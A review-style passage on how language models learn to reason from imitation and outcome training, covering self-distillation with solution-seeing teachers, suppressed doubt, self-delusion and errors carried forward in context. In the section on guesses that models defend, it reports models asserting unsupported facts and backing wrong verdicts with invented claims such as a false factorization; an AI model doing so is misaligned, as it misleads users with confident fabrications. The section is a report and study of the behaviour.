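In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) print two answers to the problem of finding how many whole numbers $n$ make a certain square root real. The short answer derives two contradictory conditions ($n$ must be above 1,000 and at most 100), drops the first and gives 100. The long answer tests a number from each interval, with several interruptions that begin "Wait", and correctly gives 901. Engineers can train a model to write like the long answer by ordinary imitation,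 using the same next-token loss as in behavioral cloning.

### Copying a search that failed

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions written by a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview. The training never scored Qwen2.5's own answers. Before training, Qwen2.5 almost never backtracked, and phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" were virtually absent from its answers to AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from an American school mathematics competition. Afterwards it wrote more than a hundred such phrases per answer, and its accuracy on these problems rose from 16.7% to 40.0%. It also wrote several times as many on the AIME problems as on those of an easier test, so it had learned to search longer on harder problems.

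The researchers then altered the solutions before training, to find out what the model was learning from. Some alterations changed the content of the steps but kept their order, while others disrupted the order. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
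| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Sentences with phrases such as "Wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| Reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Differences of three points in this table mean little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of related methods, reports that two runs with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. The damage from breaking up the order of the steps is larger, and it grew as the researchers altered more steps. Content also matters beyond some point, since a model trained on reasoning with every digit replaced was right 2.7% of the time.

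Li and colleagues' experiment with wrong-answer solutions bears most directly on whether a model copies persistence from its demonstrators. Every search in that training set failed, so no example showed checking or backtracking leading to a correct answer. The model still learned to check and backtrack, which made it more accurate. Because the loss has no term for success and the recordings contained no success to copy, the model must have taken its persistence from the form of the recorded search.

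This evidence is limited because the original model already knew a good deal of mathematics, and a solution with a wrong answer may consist mostly of sound steps. QwQ may also have acquired its habits through outcome training, in which case it learned them because they were useful, even though their usefulness played no part in the copy's learning.

The model trained on shuffled steps copied the signs of persistence without the order that makes them useful. More than 92% of its answers opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made. Another model, trained with two thirds of the steps deleted, used 45 times as many such phrases as the original and was still slightly less accurate. An observer who judged persistence by vocabulary would have rated both models highly.

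Li and colleagues also fine-tuned on short worked solutions from a public collection. Accuracy fell on all four tests, on one from 84.8% to 70.4%. This fits the expectation that an imitator learns little about searching from people who write up solutions they already know. However, those solutions differed from QwQ's in authorship and style as well as in what they left out.

### Demonstrators who had seen the solution

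A cleaner comparison keeps the demonstrator the same and varies only what it knows. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and had it answer them with different amounts of help. In each answer they counted ten words that often express doubt: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

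| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Length in tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

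Shorter answers account for much of the fall from 182.5 doubt words to 8.8, but the rate per thousand tokens also fell by two thirds. Surprisingly, the second row shows that a model given the final answer and a tidy explanation of it used doubt words almost as often as one given neither. Their use fell sharply only when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow and condense.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers, one that it had written without help and one that it had written with the full solution in view. Neither version saw any solutions during testing.

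| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Trained on answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Trained on answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

All 1,600 training answers were correct and came from the same model, so neither wrong demonstrations nor an unfamiliar style can explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the writer having the solution, which let it go straight from one step to the next knowing that each would work. The imitator copies this directness even when it is guessing the next step. Theory predicts this error whenever a demonstrator acts on information the imitator lacks. The researchers did not measure whether the imitator also became more likely to stick with its first idea, as the latching bandit did.

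The answers in one set were also longer, at about 12,000 tokens each compared with 2,000 in the other. A model that has learned to write briefly might do badly on hard problems whether or not it expresses doubt. Because hidden information, missing doubt and brevity occurred together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, did not show solutions to the model that wrote the training answers. The researchers instructed it to proceed without expressing uncertainty or doubt, then again kept 800 correct answers and fine-tuned on them. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50.0% to 30.0% (15 to 9 of 30 problems), and a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (24 to 13). Three other models' scores also fell.

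The writer in this experiment knew no more than the imitator, so training on answers that express no doubt can do harm even when no information is hidden from the imitator. Hidden information is one way such answers arise, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has to ask the writer to leave out doubt. The brevity of the answers is still a possible cause of the harm in both studies.

A similar number of examples can also add the habit. The companion study fine-tuned several models on a public set of 800 solutions in which "Wait" appears an average of 77 times per answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in some models and fell in others. The models that improved were those that already gave words like "Wait" a reasonable probability where the solutions used them. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is an easily taught habit of language, since 800 examples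 are far too few to teach much mathematics. Fine-tuning might change a goal as quickly as a habit, so the speed of the change alone doesn't show whether the model had a goal or a habit.

### Teachers that see the solution

Engineers now create this situation deliberately. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives privileged information, such as a worked solution, which the student won't have when it is used. Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works on the method and its variants, most of them from 2026.

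Training goes as follows. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, which has the same problem plus the solution, reads the attempt and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the form that Kim and colleagues use, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

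where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the attempt so far and $c$ is the privileged information. KL measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The method is attractive because it gives feedback on every token and needs no larger model. In the version that Robert and Qader describe in most detail, the student writes a single attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, where reinforcement learning typically needs eight attempts of up to 16,000.

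When training starts, teacher and student are the same network, so any difference between their probabilities comes from $c$. For a particular token $y_t$ the difference is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which measures how much the solution raises or lowers the chance of that token. Suppose the student would write "Wait" at some point with probability 0.20 and the teacher with probability 0.02. The logarithm is then −2.3, and training pushes the word down. If the next number in the calculation has probability 0.3 for the student and 0.9 for the teacher, the logarithm is +1.1, and training pushes the number up. Robert and Qader cite work by Shen and colleagues which found this pattern in practice. The informed teacher favoured tokens that the solution already implied and penalized words of deliberation, for which it had no further use. In Kim and colleagues'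 measurements, teacher and student disagreed about "Hmm" at the start of a sentence up to 6.8 times as much as about an average token.

The arrangement closely resembles counterfactual teaching, which Ortega and colleagues proposed as a cure for self-delusion. In the bandit, however, every pull gives feedback from the environment, while a model working through a proof on its own gets none. The model can detect a wrong step only by checking its earlier work, which a teacher that knows the solution doesn't need to do.

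Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in this way on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher saw the full solution with its reasoning, and by less when the teacher saw the solution without the reasoning. Updating the teacher along with the student made the drop larger, apparently because the student's increased confidence made the teacher even more confident.

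One of the AIME problems asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers read across add up to 999 and the numbers read down add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in the top row must add up to 8, but it counted 1,000 arrangements without applying that constraint. It then tested its conditions on the example given in the problem, which satisfies them whether or not the count uses the constraint, and stopped. The model could have reached the correct answer, 45, from the facts it already had.

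### Which information harms, and where

Researchers disagree about which privileged information is dangerous. Robert and Qader propose that it is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it sees, and harmful if the student has to presuppose it. They borrow this rule from robotics, where a car with only a camera can learn from a teacher that knows the exact layout of the road, because the camera shows the layout too. They use the rule to rank kinds of help from riskiest to safest: a bare final answer, a worked solution, the full reasoning, a plan of the steps, a list of marking criteria, and feedback on errors. They describe the ranking as only partly supported.

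Some evidence is consistent with both ends of this range. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which students scored 59.5 when the teacher saw only the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step, though the teacher in that comparison was a stronger model. In another comparison, by Kara and Ersoy, a critique that rewrote only the faulty steps of the student's own attempt beat a full reference solution by about five points. Such a critique refers mostly to things the student can see.

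Other results don't fit this pattern. Kim and colleagues found that a teacher did more damage when it was given the full reasoning than when it was given only the tidy solution, although both contained the answer. According to Robert and Qader, Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer alone barely changed the performance of reasoning models. Full demonstrations gave the best results when the models could write only short outputs and poor results when they could write long ones.

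Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of the privileged information from the effect of the training procedure itself. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) added the missing control, a teacher with no help. They compared it with teachers given one of six kinds of help, from the bare answer to the full reasoning, on 5,319 mathematics problems. During training, the student answered directly. The teacher only scored the student's text, but did so in the mode the model uses for lengthy reasoning. The researchers then tested the student with lengthy reasoning switched on.

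With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the unaided teacher raised accuracy by 1.8 points. A teacher that saw the answer to a different problem raised it by 1.7 points, one that saw the full reasoning by 2.4, and one that saw a polished solution by 3.1. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on seeing the solution, and the extra benefit of the polished solution was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of help at once.

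Zhang and colleagues then let the student reason at length during training as well. The same solutions that had accompanied gains in performance now accompanied declines, with each of the three kinds of help they tried. A second family of models showed the same reversal with the full reasoning. Kaur and colleagues had similarly found that privileged information hurt reasoning models but helped models trained only to follow instructions. A student that answers directly has little searching to lose, which would explain both results. However, the switch to long reasoning also changed how much of each attempt was used for training. The training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which included all of a direct answer but only the opening of a long one.

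The informed teacher lowered the measured probability of words such as "wait" in both direct answers and long reasoning, but only training on long reasoning did harm. This is evidence that suppressed doubt is not the whole explanation.

The harm also seems to depend on the subject. Earlier work found that self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set contains only six types of question, which appear in both training and testing, whereas their mathematics tests use unfamiliar problems. A student model trained to balance chemical equations can go straight to the answer because it has already learned the information its teacher had.

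They tested this explanation within mathematics by varying the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With 128 or fewer, the student quickly scored well on the problems it was practising, with answers as little as an eighth of the original length. Its accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell, and it fell further when there were fewer training problems. So answering more directly works on familiar problems but reduces accuracy on others. This experiment supports their explanation better than the comparison with chemistry does, because mathematics and chemistry differ in many other ways.

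Tasks that give feedback are another exception. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle customer requests and plan trips by calling software tools. The privileged information was a list of a stronger model's tool calls, with or without their details, or a hint summarizing them. Models trained this way did better than models that first imitated the stronger model's full reasoning and then trained on rewards. A model that looks up the wrong order in such a task will see the wrong order in the result, so it can discover the mistake even if it didn't doubt itself beforehand. Ortega and colleagues expected hidden information to do little harm once observations reveal it. But Penaloza and colleagues also rewarded successful attempts, so their results don't show that imitating an informed teacher would have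 been safe by itself.

### Whether doubt is only a style

The word "wait" may be only a mannerism, in which case counting it measures how a model writes and gives little evidence of how it searches. The companion study cites D'Aliberti and Ribeiro, who found that such words are only weakly related to better answers, and Liu and colleagues, who found that apparent reflection is often repetition. Li and colleagues' experiment seems to support this view, because removing every sentence with a doubt phrase from the training data lowered performance by only about three points. Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the training pressure on such words, and the student model still used them about as rarely as before.

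Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test by penalizing the ten doubt words during reinforcement learning. Their method normally gives each token in an attempt credit if the attempt scored better than others at the same problem, and a penalty if it scored worse. In this test, the doubt words always received a penalty of at least 0.5, even in correct attempts. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, as under self-distillation, though the decline was smaller. They suggest that the list missed other ways of expressing doubt. Penalizing ordinary words such as "might" and "check" could also disturb a model's reasoning in ways unrelated to doubt.

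The companion study did no training and instead blocked such words while two larger models were answering. Performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other words, which suggests that the doubt was more than a preference for a few words.

The changes also went beyond the ten words. Another language model counted every expression of uncertainty in the answers, and the average fell from 21.4 per answer before training to 9.2 after self-distillation. The trained model's probabilities for the next token also became more concentrated, and their average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. A change of style can also make the next word more predictable, so the drop in entropy is weaker evidence than it looks.

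The results are easier to reconcile if words of doubt matter mainly because of the search that accompanies them. Li and colleagues deleted sentences containing "Wait" but kept the second attempts that followed, and their model still learned to make second attempts. Answers written with a solution in view also lacked the second attempts. Kim and colleagues also told the informed teacher to include as much uncertainty as it could. It wrote 31.4 doubt words per answer instead of 8.8, but the student's accuracy still fell substantially, presumably because a teacher that knows the solution can sound hesitant without exploring anything.

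Yet the words can set off a search. Researchers in the companion study took failed attempts by two models that rarely corrected themselves, cut them off partway, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. Around 15% of the failures turned into correct answers, although the phrase gave no hint of what was wrong. When the researchers cut the attempts at 90% of their length and added nothing, almost none recovered. A sequence model doesn't need to want to be right for this to work, because it continues text the way similar texts continued, and in those texts a check usually follows "Wait, is that correct?"

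Reasoning models in the companion study also corrected themselves when nothing had visibly gone wrong. On average, only about a quarter of these unprompted corrections occurred in attempts that were actually going wrong. A habit copied from demonstrators would produce such unneeded corrections. But so might caution in a system that aimed for the right answer, because an extra check takes little effort and a missed error can make the whole solution wrong.

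### Guesses that models defend

Well-informed writers state facts flatly and then support them. A model that has learned to write this way will also do so when it is guessing, as one model did when it attributed a research paper to "Maxwell".

Researchers described the problem in models that are now obsolete. In a 2023 lecture John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that training a model to imitate the answers of people who know more than it does teaches it to make things up, because it learns to assert facts it doesn't have. The same year Muru Zhang and four co-authors asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models usually gave a verdict first and, when it was wrong, supported it with false claims such as an invented factorization. Asked about those claims separately, GPT-4 recognized 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%, so the models had argued for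 mistakes they could have detected. Current reasoning models work through a problem before they commit to an answer, so these rates no longer apply.

The companion study cites later work from 2024 and 2025 that comes closer to isolating the cause. Several groups found that language models correct an error when someone else supplies it but fail to correct the same error in their own output. Since the error is the same, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Self-delusion would explain it, because a model that takes its own words for those of an informed author has less reason to question them. The way people edit may add to the effect. Writers usually delete the mistakes they find in their own drafts, so published text contains many corrections of other people's errors and few of the author's own.

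## Experiments on whether outcome training corrects the imitator's errors

Imitation gives language models little practice at correcting their own errors, because the sequences they copy contain the demonstrators' mistakes rather than the models' own. In outcome training, the model makes the attempts itself, without the information that only the demonstrators had, and the training signal depends on how those attempts ended.

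Engineers can label every attempt truthfully as a success or a failure, retrain on the successes alone, or use reinforcement learning. The choice matters because a system can learn how its attempts usually end without learning to make better ones.

### A padlock with a secret code

Douglas and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 with a simulated padlock. It has 15 two-way switches and opens as soon as they match a secret code. The switches start in a random arrangement, and the player flips one per turn. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five change. The demonstrators knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips. A model trained on their games can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the other five.

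Because the demonstrators always opened the lock, the model predicted that its own flips would open it too. The researchers measured this self-delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and 1.386 when the model assigns probability 1 to the lock opening but the true chance is one in four.

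They then let the model play, relabelled its unsuccessful attempts as failures and fine-tuned it on the results. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on random flips.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Demonstrations, then its own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random flips only | not reported | 0.05% |

Fine-tuning cut the delusion measure to about an eighth of its earlier value because it broke the link between the flips and the code. A demonstrator flips the thirteenth switch only when the code requires it, whereas the model is guessing when it flips that switch, and it learns from its own games how often such guesses fail. Unlike the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed, this remedy doesn't need a demonstrator who knows the code, but it does need a task that engineers can run repeatedly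 with a new code each time.

The model opened only slightly more locks than before. The percentages are consistent with 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 attempts, and if those are the counts, chance could easily explain the difference. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches once tries 6 of their 32 possible settings, which would open about 19% of locks, close to both models' success rates. A player could try all 32 settings in 31 flips by flipping one switch at a time in the right order.

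Correcting the model's belief about success therefore does not necessarily improve its search. The fine-tuned model had learned that the lock often stays shut. Douglas and colleagues expected that it would now choose better strategies, such as trying more combinations, when told in advance that it would succeed, but the 15-switch results show little sign of this. The reason may be that the model was trained on its own earlier games, which presumably contained few second passes through the switches.

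### Retraining on successes

Training only on successful attempts changes which actions the model learns to take. In Douglas and colleagues' three-card game, opening with a heart wins half the time, and opening with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds. The diamond is the better opening, but because of predictor-policy incoherence, a model trained on random players and conditioned on winning chooses it only a third of the time.

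Suppose the model now plays many games and trains only on those it wins. If $\pi_k$ is its policy after $k$ rounds of this, the next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, P_k(\text{win} \mid s, a),$$

where $P_k(\text{win} \mid s, a)$ is the current policy's chance of winning after it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Each action gains or loses probability according to how often it has led to a win. The table applies the formula to the card game. The first round has the same effect as telling the original model that it will win.

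| Rounds of training on wins | Odds of opening with a diamond rather than a heart | Wins after a diamond | Wins after a heart | Games won overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1:1 | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 1:2 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 1:1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 2:1 | 100% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 4:1 | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The first round of training corrects the later moves but makes the opening worse, because most random players who opened with a diamond went on to waste it. After that round, opening with a diamond wins twice as often as opening with a heart, so each further round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. By the ninth round, the odds are 128 to 1.

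Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy and that the incoherence disappears in the limit. They assume a fixed starting point and a finite number of situations, actions and steps. They also assume that the player can see the current situation, and that each attempt either succeeds or fails, with a probability that depends on the final situation and action. The first policy must give every available action a nonzero probability, and each round must reproduce the distribution of winning attempts exactly, which in practice would take unlimited attempts and a perfect fit.

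Some of these assumptions limit what outcome training can correct. If the demonstrators never took an action and the imitator gives it zero probability, multiplying that probability by the action's chance of winning still gives zero. In the game with glass-lidded boxes under a cloth, a model that never lifts the cloth would not learn to lift it. The theorem also doesn't cover the padlock, because the player can't see the code.

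The formula also implies that retraining on successes removes a copied habit only if the habit makes success less likely. People at the jammed drawer jiggled it twice as often as they pushed and then pulled. If both methods open drawers equally often, a system retrained on its successes will keep that two-to-one preference however long it trains. It will stop giving up after the first round, though, because no successful attempt ends that way.

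The proof also includes the stronger claim that equally good actions always keep their original proportions. That holds for a single decision but can fail in longer tasks. Suppose that opening with a heart always won. Opening with a diamond could also lead to certain victory, but the first round of training would still shift the odds to 1:4 against the diamond, because random players so often lost after opening with it. Later rounds of training would leave the odds there. The final policy would still be optimal, so the theorem's main conclusion holds.

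Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and had it play a random opponent. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own games, and did so again once it had improved. The results are averages over four repetitions, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Incoherence is the KL divergence between the model's play with and without conditioning on winning.

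| Fine-tuning rounds | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round. They also rose for games in which the model moved second, even though fine-tuning used only games in which it moved first. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and for the first player it ended slightly above its starting value. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit. But the renewed rise makes the experiment weak evidence that reduced incoherence improved the scores, because practice could have improved the model in other ways.

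### Practising on planted mistakes

Generating and scoring a model's own attempts takes a lot of compute, so Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a substitute that takes less in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They took correct worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles, planted errors in a fifth of them, and followed each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then fine-tuned three small language models to produce that sentence and the correction but not the error.

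The models learned to detect planted errors but often missed real ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by an otherwise identical model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of real errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it. Accuracy barely improved on multiplication, but on Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the three models.

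The planted errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them for each of 100 real multiplication errors, and these included exact copies of at least 95% of the real errors. They conclude that models need practice on errors in the contexts where the models make them. A possible reason is that a model assigns a low probability to a randomly planted error but a high probability to the errors it makes itself, and it may have learned to treat improbable steps as errors.

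Wu and colleagues suggest that this explains why reinforcement learning has been so effective at teaching self-correction, but they did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison. A model can also learn from its own mistakes without a score for the outcome. Hu and colleagues' robots learned to recover by ordinary imitation, from recordings that started with the robots' own mistakes.

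### Pressing the same button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning on bandits described in text. The prompt describes a room with, for example, ten coloured buttons that give different average rewards. It also lists each press so far and its reward, and the model chooses the next button. The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

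To test for repetition, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to a hundred times in a row. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, whereas the largest chose it 14% of the time. They attribute this bias to supervised pretraining and compare it to the copycat problem in cloned policies. The bias resembles latching, but the test can't show whether the model treated the presses as evidence that someone knew the button was good or just continued a pattern.

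The larger models stopped exploring too early. Over 50 presses they tried about six or seven of the ten buttons and otherwise kept to the best one so far, while the smallest model tried four. The largest model often failed to follow a rule for exploring even when it had correctly worked out what the rule recommended. The rule was upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard method that favours buttons the player has seldom tried. When instructed to work through UCB, the model identified the recommended button 87% of the time. In those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the one that the rule rated highest among those already tried.

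The researchers then trained the two smaller models on the rewards from their own presses. Each model wrote brief reasoning before every press, and training reinforced the two together. Both models lost less reward than before. The smallest model tried fewer buttons at first, but by the end of training the share of buttons it tried had risen by 12 percentage points. Its rate of choosing the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% when that button had appeared no more than ten times in a row, but stayed high after long runs of the same button.

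Both models still explored less well than the UCB rule. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried from about 50% to 70%. With ordinary rewards alone, it had learned to explore too little, perhaps because an exploratory press often yields less reward than the best button found so far, and its benefit comes later.

Imitation worked at least as well when the model had a suitable demonstrator. Schmied and colleagues trained a model to imitate the UCB rule on 32,000 runs, and it did about as well as the rule itself. That fits the theory of self-delusion, because the rule bases every press on results that the imitator can also see. So the repetition came from what the models had imitated, and imitating a demonstrator that explored was enough to correct it. However, the untrained models weren't pure imitators, because Google had already tuned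 them to follow instructions, which may have changed how they explore.

### Errors in a model's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes in a task that requires no search. A prompt assigns a whole number to each of a list of five-letter words. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They gave credit for each correct addition even if the previous total was wrong, so that one error did not automatically count against every later answer.

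The model added correctly less often at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. Next-token prediction would encourage this, since a record full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum.

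The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models run in thinking mode, where they reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at success rather than at the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may instead have worked out each turn separately, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

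The comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome training, because thinking mode also changes how much the model computes before it answers and what remains in its history. Showing an ordinary model only the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning, without further training. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove self-conditioning. To isolate the effect of outcome training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it, with the same history and amount of reasoning.

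Switching thinking on or off in a single network doesn't provide this comparison either, because the weights, including any effects of outcome training, stay the same in both modes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, turned thinking off in Qwen3-8B by changing only the prompt. If the same network makes self-conditioned errors in only one mode, its training can't be the whole explanation.

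Serval's study shows how persistently such a model can continue from a wrong value. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to number a long series of records. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps across 20 undisturbed runs. Serval then repeated the runs and, once in each run, after about a hundred records, added ten to the number in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

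Continuing from the last number is a sensible way to do this task, so the result doesn't show that the model mistook its own error for an informed person's statement. The result does show that outside evidence can override the history, although a single reminder was less reliable. In a harder version, irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never returned to the right count, and four did but later went wrong again. Serval tested neither thinking nor outcome training, so the study can't distinguish between Sinha and colleagues' explanations.

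Some kinds of error in a model's context can mislead it even when it thinks before answering. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, asked them to check it, and then had them solve the problem. The table shows the models' accuracy on ten AIME 2024 problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in view |
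|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.1% | 11.9% |

The strongest models' accuracy barely changed on these problems, though GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on a similar set from 2025. The last two rows show models trained in different ways. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B partly by reinforcement learning, while the DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitating a larger model's answers. Both lost about two thirds of their accuracy. They differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but outcome training did not prevent GPT-OSS-20B from losing accuracy.

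Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly rejected the solution, it did much worse than with no solution in view, though the Nemotron models largely recovered. Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because it let them measure how similar two solutions were in structure. Attempts made with a wrong solution in view were more similar to it than independent attempts were.

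The wrong solutions came from other models, so these tests don't directly measure how a model responds to its own failures. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B persisted in a sense by repeatedly revising its own answer, and its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy rose when it instead answered many times from scratch and the researchers took the most common answer.

Small models that call software tools have the same problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why they repeat a call that has just failed, and separates the effect of the failed call's text from that of the error message. Deleting both would leave no failed call to copy, but it would also remove the information about what went wrong. The paper instead keeps the history and blocks the model from producing that exact call again. This prevents one form of repetition but does not train the model to look for another method.

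A model's ability to solve a problem only partly protects it from the effects of earlier errors in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how often models solved problems with and without such errors. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, success without errors only weakly predicted success after two errors (a correlation of 0.30) and did not predict success after ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation after two errors was higher, at 0.52.

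### Robots that practise

Robots can also train on the results of their own attempts. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that learns first from demonstrations and then from practice. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. Training labels each action by whether it led to a better result than that network predicted, and the robot then chooses every action with the favourable label as an input. This refines the method of conditioning an imitator on success, because the label applies to single actions and depends partly on the robot's own failures.

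The company reported that the method more than doubled the robot's output on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The training data also included corrections by human operators who took over during the robot's attempts. Hu and colleagues found that such corrections improve a robot even under pure imitation, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the robot learned from its successes and failures alone.

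## Evidence on whether outcome training gives an imitator goals of its own

Outcome training can make an imitator more successful in two ways. It may make the useful habits that the imitator copied more common. Or it may build a goal, meaning an internal state that represents the outcome and directs whatever means the system has toward it, including combinations that no demonstrator showed. Either change could make the system more persistent, so greater persistence doesn't show which one took place.

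The two hypotheses predict different behaviour when the outcome changes. Suppose a robot learned by imitating people trying to open jammed drawers, and engineers then rewarded it for taking a key out of a drawer. If they put the key on a shelf in plain view, a robot that only acquired stronger habits should keep working at the drawer, while a robot with the goal of getting the key should reach for the shelf. If someone replaces the lock that the key opened and tells the robot that the key is useless, the robot with only habits should try as hard as before, while the one with the goal should stop.

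An imitator might pass both tests before any outcome training, because the people in the recordings also reached for keys on shelves and lost interest in useless ones. The relevant measure is therefore how much the same system's response changes during outcome training.

### Selection without a goal

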